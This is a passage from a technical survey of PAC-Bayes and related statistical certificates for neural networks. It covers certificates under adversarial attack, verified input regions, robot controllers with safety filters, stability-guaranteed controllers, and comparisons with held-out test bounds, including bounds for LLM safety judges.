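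Their predictor therefore contains two kinds of randomness. It draws a network from a Gaussian posterior over the weights and then smooths that network over noisy copies of the input. The certificate takes these steps:

1. Draw 300 networks from the posterior.
2. For each network and picture, use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability.
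3. Count an error if the label is wrong or the resulting radius is below $\rho$.
4. Correct the count for wrong radius calculations, each of which has a failure probability of 0.001, and for having drawn only 300 networks.
5. Put the result and the KL divergence into the Seeger–Langford bound.

They certified a network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10, learning the prior from 50% and 70% of the training data respectively. Checking each of the remaining 15,000 CIFAR-10 images against every network takes about 45 billion runs. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

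Mustafa and colleagues report the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks under attack, on both data sets, and describe them as barely above the corresponding error on held-out pictures. They give the values only as curves over the attack radius. The learned prior was essential on CIFAR-10, where posteriors with a data-free prior did no better than random guessing. Training on attacked pictures improved the certificates without widening the gap between error on the sample and error on new data. Training a network without input noise and smoothing it only afterwards gave poor results.

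The amount of noise limits the certified radius. Even if the network gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the lower limit on $p_A$ is only 0.9993, which allows a radius of 3.2 times $s$. With $s = 0.25$ the maximum radius is therefore 0.8, and the published bounds stop being useful at about 0.7. With $s = 0.5$ the maximum is 1.6, but the bounds for small radii are worse because the network has to classify noisier pictures.

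The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the final certificate. In the main text, the correction for sampling networks divides by the number of images, while in the appendix it divides by the number of networks. The appendix version is correct, because the correction accounts for having sampled only 300 networks. At an empirical adversarial risk of 40% on CIFAR-10, it adds about nine percentage points, whereas the main-text version adds about one. The main text also omits the failure probability of the radius calculations, but this adds only 0.1 points. The code is public, so readers can check which version produced the plotted values.

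Later work uses similar designs or simpler models. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a PAC-Bayes margin bound for a smoothed majority vote with a certified radius. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives generalization certificates for linear regression under adversarial attack.

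### Averaging over perturbations instead

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid verification altogether by certifying a weaker property. They choose a probability distribution over changes to each input and bound the average error on inputs changed in this way. They also define an averaged-max risk, which counts an error if at least one of $k$ sampled changes fools the predictor. Their own analysis puts these quantities in order:

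$$\text{averaged risk} \;\le\; \text{averaged-max risk} \;\le\; \text{adversarial risk}$$

An upper limit on either of the first two therefore does not limit the adversarial risk. A predictor could withstand 99.9% of the changes drawn from the distribution and fail on one that an attacker can easily find. Viallard and colleagues also relate the averaged risk to the adversarial risk through the total variation distance between the sampled changes and the worst ones. Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice.

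However, the certificates are easy to compute. Changes to the same picture are not independent, so the complexity term depends only on the number of pictures, not on how many changes are sampled for each. The experiments used votes among decision trees on two-class tasks, with 5,000 pictures for the bound. Viallard and colleagues created the changes by attacking the prior's vote with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and then adding 100 different small random shifts.

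| Telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, changes of length about 1 | Test error, averaged | Certificate, averaged | Test error, averaged-max | Certificate, averaged-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pictures | 26.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 68.4% |
| Trained on attacked pictures | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 13.7% |

For the second row, an ordinary PGD attack without the random shifts produced an error of 2.8%. This suggests that the averaged risk was close to what an attacker could achieve on this easy task. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe, because a stronger one may still succeed, so even the 2.8% is only a lower limit on the adversarial risk.

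In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) start from a trained network and use no PAC-Bayes bound. They draw a large sample of inputs not used in training, then measure how far each one can move before its label changes and record the network's confidence in that label. For each confidence level, they find the smallest distance among the sampled inputs at or above that level. With high probability, only a small share of new inputs at or above any given confidence level have a distance smaller than the one found for that level.

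This works at every confidence level at once because the sample is an $\epsilon$-net, meaning that it contains at least one member of every set in a given family that has probability at least $\epsilon$. Here each set consists of the inputs with a confidence above one threshold and a distance below another. If no sampled input belongs to such a set, the set's probability must be below $\epsilon$. The family is simple enough that the necessary sample size does not depend on the size of the network or of its inputs. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 99% confidence, the sample must contain 989,534 inputs. Most of these are needed to cover every pair of thresholds; for a single pair fixed in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample would support the same conclusion.

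The guarantee is only as strong as the method that measures the distances. Blohm and colleagues used PGD on CIFAR-10 and in some of the MNIST runs, so those results only bound how often this attack succeeds. For the other MNIST runs they used the verifier auto_LiRPA, which gives proofs, with a smaller sample of 31,635 inputs and a limit of 5% instead of 1% on the share of exceptions. The largest network they checked with the verifier had 1.7 million weights, and the largest they checked with PGD had 9.5 million.

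Blohm and colleagues also didn't have a million independent pictures, so they added random noise to a smaller set of validation pictures. The guarantee failed on the test pictures in 19 of 230 runs, although a valid 99% guarantee should fail in only about two. They attribute most of the failures to particular splits of the data, where the noisy pictures may have differed from the true distribution. This is plausible, but it means that the experiments did not meet the theorem's i.i.d. assumption. The method also needs no true labels. It checks only whether the network's label stays the same, so a network that labels every picture a 7 would pass.

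### Taking credit for a verified region

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, ask whether a proof about one part of the input space can tighten a bound on the ordinary error rate. They assume a network fixed before anyone draws the evaluation sample, so their starting point is the plain inequality for a single network, without a prior or posterior. A verifier has shown that the network makes no errors in some region, and a new example falls into that region with a known probability $p$. With $a = \delta^{1/n}$, their main theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

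$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac12\,\ln\frac{(1-p)+\sqrt{(1-p)^2+4ap}}{2a}}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.0387 when $p = 0$, the same as without verification. It falls to 0.0316 at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 1$ it is still 0.0274, although the verifier has proved that the network never errs, so its risk is zero. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge this and attribute it to the inequality they used to get a closed formula.

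The proof has a more serious flaw. It adds up the gaps between the risk and the loss on each example, but counts the gap as zero for examples inside the region. The loss on those examples is zero, so the gap, which is the risk minus the loss, is $R(h)$ for each of them.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Take a network that is always right inside a region with $p = 0.5$ and always wrong outside it. Its risk is 50%, and the number of errors in a sample of 1,000 is distributed like the number of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the theorem adds 6.8 percentage points to the observed error rate, so the bound fails whenever the sample contains 432 errors or fewer. This happens with a probability of about one in 100,000, ten times the permitted value. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound fails in this example only about 2% of the time, because slack elsewhere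 in the proof compensates for the mistake. The theorem is least reliable at the high confidence levels that a safety engineer might choose.

There is a simpler and valid way to use the same information. If the network makes no errors inside the region, then

$$R(h) = (1-p)\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ is the error rate on examples outside it. The sample points that fall outside are an i.i.d. sample from that part of the distribution. The team can bound $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ with them and multiply by $1-p$. If exactly a share $1-p$ of the sample falls outside, the added terms compare as follows.

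| $p$ | Walker and Lomuscio's theorem | Direct identity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 points | 3.87 points |
| 0.5 | 3.16 points | 2.74 points |
| 0.9 | 2.81 points | 1.22 points |
| 1 | 2.74 points | 0 |

Even this improvement is mostly an artefact of the square-root formula. Suppose the network makes 30 errors on the 1,000 examples and $p = 0.5$. Inverting the binary KL divergence, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ as the only complexity term because the network is fixed, gives a limit of 4.51% without the verified region. With it, the 30 errors fall among the 500 examples outside the region, which gives a limit of 8.95% there and 4.48% overall. Verifying half of the distribution lowers the limit by only 0.03 percentage points because the inverted bound already accounts for errors being rare, so knowing that a region contains none tightens it very little.

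The region is more useful for deciding which examples to label. If the team sorts unlabelled inputs and pays for 1,000 labels only outside the region, the same 6% error rate there gives an overall limit of 4.0%.

Walker and Lomuscio also offer a version without a closed formula, which appears to do much better. For 100 examples and an observed error rate of 5%, they calculate that a region with $p = 0.21$ would halve the added term, whereas the direct identity reduces it by 11%. But they treat the observed error rate as fixed while averaging over the samples that determine it, so the result is not a valid bound. They did not test either version on a real network.

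The value of $p$ is unknown in practice, but a team can estimate it from the share of fresh inputs that fall in the region and use a lower confidence limit, as Walker and Lomuscio sketch in an appendix. These inputs need no labels if the team assumes that the true label is the same throughout the region, which no verifier can prove. The volume of the region is not a substitute for $p$. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written with Airbus, uses a solver to bound the volume of input space where a network that estimates aircraft braking distance violates monotonicity, but a small volume may still contain most actual landings.

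For images, $p$ is likely to be almost zero. Walker's own summary, *Tightening the Verification of PAC Bounds using Formal Verification Results*, describes the verified regions as neighbourhoods of the training points. Two people's handwritten sevens usually differ by nearly the full range of brightness in some pixel, so a new image will hardly ever fall within a small distance of a training image. A large $p$ is more realistic for a controller whose input is a few measurements.

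The region must also be independent of the sample used in the bound. If a team draws the neighbourhoods around the evaluation examples, every correctly labelled example with a successful proof lies inside the region by construction. The estimate of $p$ from that sample is then near 100%, though the true value may be close to zero. Neighbourhoods around training pictures are acceptable if the evaluation sample is separate.

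### Verifying a whole set of weights

A verifier can also treat the weights as intervals and try to prove that every network whose weights lie in the resulting box has a property on a region of inputs. Wicker and colleagues introduced this approach for Bayesian neural networks in 2020, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) places it between the verification of finished networks and the verification of training. The posterior is a known distribution, so we can calculate the probability of each box. Adding up the probabilities of non-overlapping boxes for which the proof succeeds gives a lower limit $q$ on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has the property.

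This limit complements a Gibbs certificate. Suppose the certificate is 3% and the verifier shows that $q = 0.99$ for the property "every picture in this region gets the label stop sign". The Gibbs predictor then has at most a 1% chance of giving another label to any given picture in the region, however rare such pictures are. The 1% limit requires no data sample and no $\delta$.

Someone who submits the same picture repeatedly gets a new network each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a wrong label, the probability of at least one wrong label in 100 attempts can be as high as 63%. A majority vote over the posterior doesn't have this weakness. If $q$ is above one half, most networks give the right label for every picture in the region, so the vote is right on all of them. A team that draws one network and keeps it can verify that network directly.

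The method could also help to certify the trained network at the centre of the posterior, a task for which the product of spectral norms made the margin argument useless. The team would confine the posterior to a box that extends a distance $t$ from the trained weights in each direction, and assign an example a loss of 1 unless every network within $t$ of the drawn one, weight by weight, labels it correctly. The trained network is always within $t$ of the drawn one, so the loss is 1 whenever the trained network errs. Its risk is therefore at most the Gibbs risk under this loss, which a PAC-Bayes bound can limit. To bound the empirical risk, the team would run the verifier once for each example on a box that extends $2t$ from the trained weights, and count every failed proof as an error. It is an open question whether the verifier would succeed often enough on a deep network, and none of the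 papers in this section tries this approach.

Wide posteriors are the main obstacle to scaling. For a network with a million independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends four standard deviations in each direction contains only about $3\times10^{-28}$ of the posterior mass, because some weight nearly always falls outside. At five standard deviations the box contains 56%, but interval propagation must then cover the worst combination of five-standard-deviation errors in all the weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs of size 1, that combination changes each output by 5,000 weight standard deviations, whereas random noise typically changes it by about 32, and the excess compounds from layer to layer.

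This approach can handle large networks only if the posterior is very narrow, which gives it a large KL divergence from a wide data-free prior. A learned prior can be just as narrow, but the posterior's centre must then stay very close to the prior's to keep the divergence small.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker apply intervals over weights to training. Their verifier follows the training procedure and bounds how far the final weights could have moved if someone had replaced some training examples. If no replacement can change the loss by much, the network cannot depend heavily on individual examples, which limits the gap between its empirical risk and its risk. The method needs no prior. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods, on tasks ranging from toy data to the final classification layer of a large language model.

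Their main theorem bounds the gap averaged over all the training sets they might have drawn. The network trained on the actual data could have a larger gap, and the version of the theorem that covers this network gives a looser bound. They hope others will apply the same idea to PAC-Bayes bounds.

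## Adding a bound to a controller with built-in guarantees

A robot's controller chooses an action many times a second, and each action changes what the robot's sensors pick up next. A verifier's proof about single outputs therefore doesn't rule out a collision a few seconds later. Some researchers build a safeguard into the controller and use a PAC-Bayes bound for the risks the safeguard doesn't cover.

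### A whole environment as one data point

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020; first version 2018) extends the bound from classifiers to policies by treating each environment as a data point. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects its run, such as the positions of obstacles, gusts of wind, or the object it has to grasp. The policy runs in each environment for a fixed number of steps and receives a cost between 0 and 1. The simplest cost is 1 if the robot hits anything and 0 if it doesn't.

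The Seeger–Langford bound then applies unchanged. The prior and posterior are distributions over policies, the empirical risk is the average cost in the training environments, and the risk is the expected cost in a new environment from the same source. The Gibbs predictor draws one policy for each new environment and keeps it for the whole run.

The sample size $n$ is the number of environments, so a thousand runs of 100 steps each give 1,000 data points, not 100,000. Steps within a run are far from independent, because they share the same obstacles and each position depends on the one before. The distribution of steps also changes with the policy, since a policy that turns left receives different images from one that turns right, whereas the layout of the room is the same under any policy. The martingale argument used to count single tokens as data points in bounds for language models would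 not solve this, because it would cover only the next step from situations already in the sample.

The per-step rate is also the wrong number to certify. A robot with an independent 0.1% chance of colliding at each step would collide in 18% of 200-step runs.

Some randomness differs from run to run even in the same environment, such as noise in a sensor. Majumdar and colleagues treat it as an extra random part $W$ of the policy, with the same distribution under the prior and the posterior. It then adds nothing to the complexity term:

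$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\times W\,\|\,P\times W) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

This requires that the noise is independent of the choice of policy and that the team can sample it.

### Simulated obstacles, a robot arm and a drone

The first experiment simulates five-second runs of a small wheeled vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. The vehicle measures distances along 20 rays and steers away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies differ in how strongly they react to each ray, and the prior gives them equal probability. The bounds hold with 99% confidence, and the measured rates come from 100,000 other simulated environments.

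| Training environments | Certified limit on the collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A hundred examples are enough here because there are only 50 policies, all equally likely under the prior, so no posterior can have a divergence above $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. A hundred would be far too few for an image network with a data-free prior. The logarithmic term, which hardly matters for image networks, is 8.8 at 1,000 environments and exceeds the divergence.

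At that size the team doesn't need PAC-Bayes. The old counting argument, with the binary KL divergence in place of the square root, has a complexity term of $\ln(50/0.01) = 8.5$ for the single best policy. That is already below the 8.8 in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the best policy's average training cost cannot be higher than a mixture's. From about 625 environments upward, counting therefore gives a lower certificate, which applies to one fixed policy instead of a random one.

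Policies with continuous parameters can't be counted. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version with ten such parameters and a Gaussian posterior. After training on 100 environments, it collided in about 7.5% of new ones, slightly less often than the version that chose among 50 policies, but its certificate was looser, at 22.4%.

In the grasping experiment, a neural network uses a depth camera image to choose where a simulated arm grips an object. The cost is 0 only if the arm lifts the object more than two centimetres. The early layers come from a network pretrained on photographs, and PAC-Bayes training sets the last three. The prior encodes the assumption that the object's centre is a good place to grip. With 2,000 training objects, the certificate limited the failure rate to 29.4%, and the arm failed on 18.0% of 1,000 new objects. Much of this gap arises because the final estimate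 used only 1,000 sampled networks. If the failure rate in training was also near 18%, that step alone adds about five points. A network with the same architecture, trained without the complexity term, failed on about 22% of the new objects.

For the hardware test, the team trained policies for a 75-gram drone in 1,000 simulated environments and obtained an upper bound of 11.4% on the failure rate. The real drone then flew at two metres per second through obstacles in a netted area and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the bound but is a weak test of it, because two failures in 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28%. The drone also has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the obstacles and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The test therefore checked the flight model but not perception,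 where learned controllers often fail.

### A safety filter that is trained, not proved

A safety filter, or shield, checks the actions a controller proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) combines a shield with a PAC-Bayes bound for a four-legged robot that uses a camera to cross furnished rooms. One policy steers the robot toward its target, a backup policy steers it away from obstacles, and a third network, the critic, selects which of the two acts.

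The critic estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle. Let $g(s)$ be a safety score that is negative while the robot is clear of obstacles, rises as it approaches one, and reaches zero on contact. For an observation $o_t$ and a proposed action $a_t$, the critic learns a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V(o_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s_t) + \gamma\max\Big\{g(s_t),\ \min_{a}V(o_{t+1},a)\Big\}$$

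As training moves $\gamma$ towards 1, $V$ approaches the worst score in the rest of the run, assuming the robot takes the proposed action now and the safest ones afterwards. If $V$ exceeds a threshold slightly below zero, the backup policy takes over. The critic can learn from near misses, whereas earlier learned filters used only labels of whether the robot collided. Across five test settings, Hsu and colleagues report 4% to 77% fewer safety violations during the second stage of training than with those filters.

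The equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a collision is unavoidable. When the dynamics are known and there are few state variables, that computation can support a proof. Here a neural network approximates the solution from camera images, and nobody has proved that its values are right. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the backup policy can fail in some rooms. In one of their examples, it steers the robot away from the target and towards a wall, and the robot does not escape.

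The filter is therefore only trained, so the PAC-Bayes bound must also cover its mistakes. Training has two stages. In the first, Sim, all the networks learn in randomised simulated rooms. Their behaviour also depends on a short list of random numbers, so different numbers lead the robot along different routes. In the second stage, Lab, the team freezes the weights and adjusts only the distribution of those random numbers, using new rooms from the source the certificate is meant to cover. The complexity term measures only this adjustment, much as the one in a certificate for a fine-tuned language model measures only the update.

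The table gives results for realistic room layouts, with 1,000 Lab rooms and 99% confidence. A run lasts up to 20 seconds, and any collision counts as a failure.

| | Certified limit on the collision rate | Collision rate in new simulated rooms | Collision rate of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 29.2% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Without the filter | 69.6% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

(The paper's text quotes the simulated test results as if they were the bounds. These figures follow its table of results.)

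The filter lowered the certified limit on the collision rate by 40 points because the robot collided less often, not because the bound became tighter. The limit is 8.6 points above the simulated collision rate with the filter and 6.3 points above it without. The real robot made three runs with each method in each of ten locations, so the 30 runs per method count as only ten data points under the rule for counting data. In one cluttered room, the backup policy kept taking over, and the robot avoided collisions but did not reach the target in any of the three runs.

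This design guarantees deterministically only that the backup policy acts whenever the critic's value crosses the threshold. The claim that the robot rarely collides is probabilistic and applies to the average over rooms. It assumes that real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Because the Lab stage was itself a simulation, it also assumes that the robot behaves in real rooms as it does in the simulator. Hsu and colleagues estimate that at least a few hundred Lab environments are needed, which they consider realistic for companies with large test fleets but not for a university laboratory. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) addresses the second assumption by computing a limit on the gap between simulated and real dynamics that holds with a stated probability.

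Later work has kept the learned filter and tested it harder. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) puts a statistical bound on the failure rate of a learned backup policy and checks the bound on 4,000 simulated maps. The policy never collided, and its only two failures were not reaching the safe region within eight seconds. The disturbances were random, so the test does not show how the policy would perform under the worst ones.

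### What a proved filter could add

Proofs exist for filters that work on an explicit model. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) study systems with a finite number of states and known probabilities for what each action does. A classical shield on such a model blocks every action that could lead to a bad state. If the system starts in a safe state, it never reaches a bad one, whatever controller the shield is guarding. This guarantee holds only within the model.

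In many settings no controller can avoid all risk, so the shield has to keep the probability of a bad outcome within a limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield cannot both enforce the limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms, each room offers an action that always causes a crash, and the limit is 50%. A controller that takes this action in only one room crashes half the time, which is acceptable, while one that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is about to take the action in one room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the other. It must therefore either block some acceptable controllers or let an unacceptable one through.

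A PAC-Bayes bound would complement a proved shield well if the data for the bound came from the real system. The proof would rule out collisions within the model, and the bound would put an upper limit on how often they happen because the model is wrong. If the data were simulated from the same model, the bound would add nothing to the proof about collisions, but it could still put an upper limit on how often the robot fails to finish its task.

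Proofs can also extend a guarantee in time. A bound on 20-second runs doesn't cover what happens after 20 seconds. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) removes this time limit, without PAC-Bayes, by using a target set that the system never leaves once inside. Data support the probabilistic claim that the system safely reaches the set within a finite time, and the set's invariance extends the guarantee to all later times.

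### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another safeguard is to train only within a family of controllers that all have some desired property. The selected controller will then have that property, however bad the data. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues apply this idea to stability in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024) and extend the work in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025).

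Stability here means that disturbances with finite total energy produce states and control inputs with finite total energy. (Other versions of the definition replace energy with a different measure of size, such as the largest value ever reached.) The system follows

$$x_t = f_t(\text{past states and inputs}) + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $w_t$ is the disturbance, and the team knows the function $f_t$. The controller works in two steps:

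1. It subtracts the model's prediction from the measured state, $\hat w_t = x_t - f_t(\text{past states and inputs})$, which recovers the disturbance.
2. It feeds the history of disturbances into a neural network $M$, whose output is the control input $u_t$.

If the model is exact, $\hat w_t$ equals $w_t$ and the input depends only on the disturbances, so the controller's own actions can't provoke ever stronger reactions from it. If $M$ is also stable, it turns finite-energy disturbances into finite-energy inputs. The system itself must already be stable, or have been stabilised by an existing controller, so its state stays finite too. In earlier work, Galimberti, Giancarlo Ferrari-Trecate and Luca Furieri proved that this construction covers all the stabilising controllers and no others. Some types of network are stable for every setting of their weights. If $M$ is one of these, training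 can search the weights without constraints, and every posterior puts all its probability on stabilising controllers.

PAC-Bayes then bounds the cost. A data point is a whole sequence of disturbances, for the same reason that an entire environment was one before. The team deploys a single controller $\theta$ drawn from the posterior, so it needs a single-draw bound. For costs between 0 and 1, with $n$ sequences and a number $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the bound is

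$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)} + \ln\frac1\delta\right) + \frac{\lambda}{8n}$$

With 100 sequences, a log-ratio of 5 nats and $\delta = 0.05$, the best $\lambda$ is 80, and the bound is the average training cost plus 0.2.

The log-ratio must be calculated for the distribution from which the team actually drew the controller. The ideal posterior, the prior reweighted by $e^{-\lambda r(\theta)}$, is too hard to sample exactly, so the 2024 paper approximates it with a set of interacting samples. The 2025 paper adds normalising flows, a kind of distribution with a computable density, so the team can calculate the correct ratio. It also gives a matching lower bound on the cost.

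Control costs usually have no upper limit, so Boroujeni and colleagues replace a cost $L$ with $\tanh(L/c)$, where $c$ is a reference value such as the cost of running the system with neither control nor noise. The transformed cost is almost proportional to $L$ when $L$ is small, then levels off below 1. It is 0.995 when $L = 3c$ and barely higher when $L = 1000c$. A certificate for the transformed cost therefore does not limit the average of the original cost, but it does limit how often that cost is high. If the certificate is 0.2, Markov's inequality shows that at most about 26% of runs can have a cost above $c$.

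The stability guarantee is therefore deterministic and needs no sample and no $\delta$. It is also modest, since a stable drone can still fly into a wall and a finite state can still be far too large. Obstacle avoidance is part of the cost, for which the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the average over a finite run. The energy-based definition of stability also excludes some common noise models. Independent Gaussian noise at every step never dies away, so its total energy is infinite, and Boroujeni and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

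Both claims depend on knowing $f_t$. Suppose a system keeps 90% of its state from one step to the next, but the model uses 80%, and the controller outputs twice the estimated disturbance. This controller would be stable if the model were exact. With the model error, each disturbance estimate includes a tenth of the previous state, which the controller doubles and feeds back, so the state grows by about 8% per step. The stability proof then fails, and so does the cost bound. Simulating runs with the wrong $f_t$ gives the wrong costs, and disturbances extracted from recorded data using it contain model errors that would change under a new controller.

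## Comparing the certificate with a held-out test

The strongest practical objection to PAC-Bayes certificates is that a held-out test needs no prior, noise or compression, works for any network, and usually gives a much tighter upper limit on the error rate. Most teams that want such a limit set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the examples they set aside, without ever computing a PAC-Bayes bound. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls the best bounds for neural networks "significantly weaker" than what an ordinary split into training and test data provides.

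### The held-out bound

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the limit from the binomial distribution. The team fixes a network and then tests it on $m$ examples that played no part in training or selection. Each example has the same chance $R$ of producing an error, independently of the others. If the network makes $k$ errors, the held-out bound is the largest error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

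$$\overline{R} = \max\left\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j} \ge \delta\right\}$$

The true risk can exceed this limit only if the number of errors fell in the lowest part of its distribution, a tail with probability below $\delta$, so the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Langford calls it essentially perfectly tight. It assumes only that the data are i.i.d., which PAC-Bayes also assumes.

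For 300 errors on 10,000 examples, the bound at 95% confidence is 3.3%. A slightly looser version replaces the binomial sum with the binary KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\Big\|\,R\right) \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

This gives 3.4%, and the square-root formula gives 4.2%. The worked PAC-Bayes example also had an empirical risk of 3%, and its sample was six times as large, but its certificate was 15.4%.

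Langford warns against the common shortcut of reporting the average error plus or minus two standard deviations. If the network makes no errors on the test, that interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is zero. In that case, the binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about $\ln(1/\delta)/m$.

The version with the binary KL divergence has the same form as the Seeger–Langford bound, with a different right-hand side. Setting the two right-hand sides equal shows how large a held-out test would have to be to give the same limit at the same observed error rate:

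$$m = \frac{n\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}$$

In the worked example $m$ is 36. The 60,000 training pictures certify about as much as 36 held-out ones would.

### Published certificates beside test errors

The last column of the table applies the same idea to published results. It gives the size of a held-out test that would produce the same limit as the certificate, at the same confidence level, if the network made errors at the measured test rate. Sizes are rounded to one significant figure.

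| Year | Work | Data | Model size | Certificate | Test error | Equivalent held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 471,000 weights | 16.1% | 3.4% | 40 |
| 2018 | Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 452 KiB | 96.5% | 40% | 2 |
| 2020 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, data-free prior | – | 21.7% | 5.1% | 30 |
| 2020 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, learned prior | – | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3,000 |
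| 2020 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, learned prior | 15 layers | 16.7% | 14.8% | 3,000 |
| 2025 | Madras and colleagues | Hate speech | – | 46.8% | 11.2% | 8 |
| 2026 | Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 18 layers | 28.1% | 5.8% | 30 |
| 2026 | Lamb and colleagues | Egida | 8 billion weights | 36.0% | 15.8% | 30 |
| 2026 | Lamb and colleagues | Aegis 2.0 | 8 billion weights | 17.8% | 15.1% | 1,000 |
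| 2026 | Lamb and colleagues | BeaverTails | 0.6 billion weights | 17.4% | 16.8% | 20,000 |
| 2026 | Lamb and colleagues | BeaverTails | 8 billion weights | 16.9% | 16.2% | 20,000 |

Each image certificate with a data-free prior is as strong as a held-out test on 40 pictures or fewer. The two with learned priors are as strong as a test on about 3,000, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had kept 30,000 and 15,000 pictures out of the prior's training and could have tested on all of them. The BeaverTails certificates are the strongest in the table and use 300,567 labelled examples.

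### What it costs to set data aside

The usual reply is that a PAC-Bayes bound lets the team train on all its data. Langford points out that for some learning problems, adding the held-out examples to the training set would take the error rate from 50% to zero. Cross-validation also uses all the data, by training several networks and testing each on a different part, but Langford found only weak general guarantees for some variants of it. A team can also test first and then retrain on all the data. The new network will probably be better, but the held-out bound doesn't cover it.

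Small samples should favour PAC-Bayes most. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared bounds on artificial tasks with 30 to 60 data points, in which a classifier had to sort points on a line into two classes. For each kind of bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 such tasks to produce the lowest possible bounds, then compared the algorithms on 1,024 new tasks. This tests each bound under the conditions most favourable to it, which nobody could do for a large network.

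With 40% of the data used to learn the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any held-out bound computed with the binary KL divergence. The exact binomial bound beat them all, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing. But the classifiers behind that winning bound had about twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes ones at the same split. So the held-out test gave the better guarantee and PAC-Bayes the better classifier. (Tests on real data are older and less favourable. According to Foong and colleagues, Langford found that held-out bounds beat PAC-Bayes on data sets of about 145 examples.)

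Lamb and colleagues compared the two bounds for safety judges, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. PAC-Bayes gave the tighter bound when the held-out share was small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10% on those two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other. Lamb and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes helps most when labels are scarce.

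I read the same results as less favourable to PAC-Bayes. A tenth of Egida is only 79 examples, and 0.1% is less than one, so PAC-Bayes may show its largest advantages over held-out tests too small for anyone to run. The held-out bound also uses the binary KL divergence, which gives a noticeably looser bound than the binomial calculation on small tests.

A team that holds data out has no reason to use the 80-bit update, whose only purpose is to keep the description short. Ordinary LoRA judges err on about 10% of Egida. If one of them made 8 errors on 79 held-out examples, the exact bound would be 17.5%, about half the best PAC-Bayes certificate of 36.0%. The study's own test set also appears to give a tighter bound for the certified judge. The published error rates on Egida are all multiples of 1/196, which suggests a test set of 196 examples. If so, the largest Qwen judge made 31 errors,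 and its held-out bound is about 21%.

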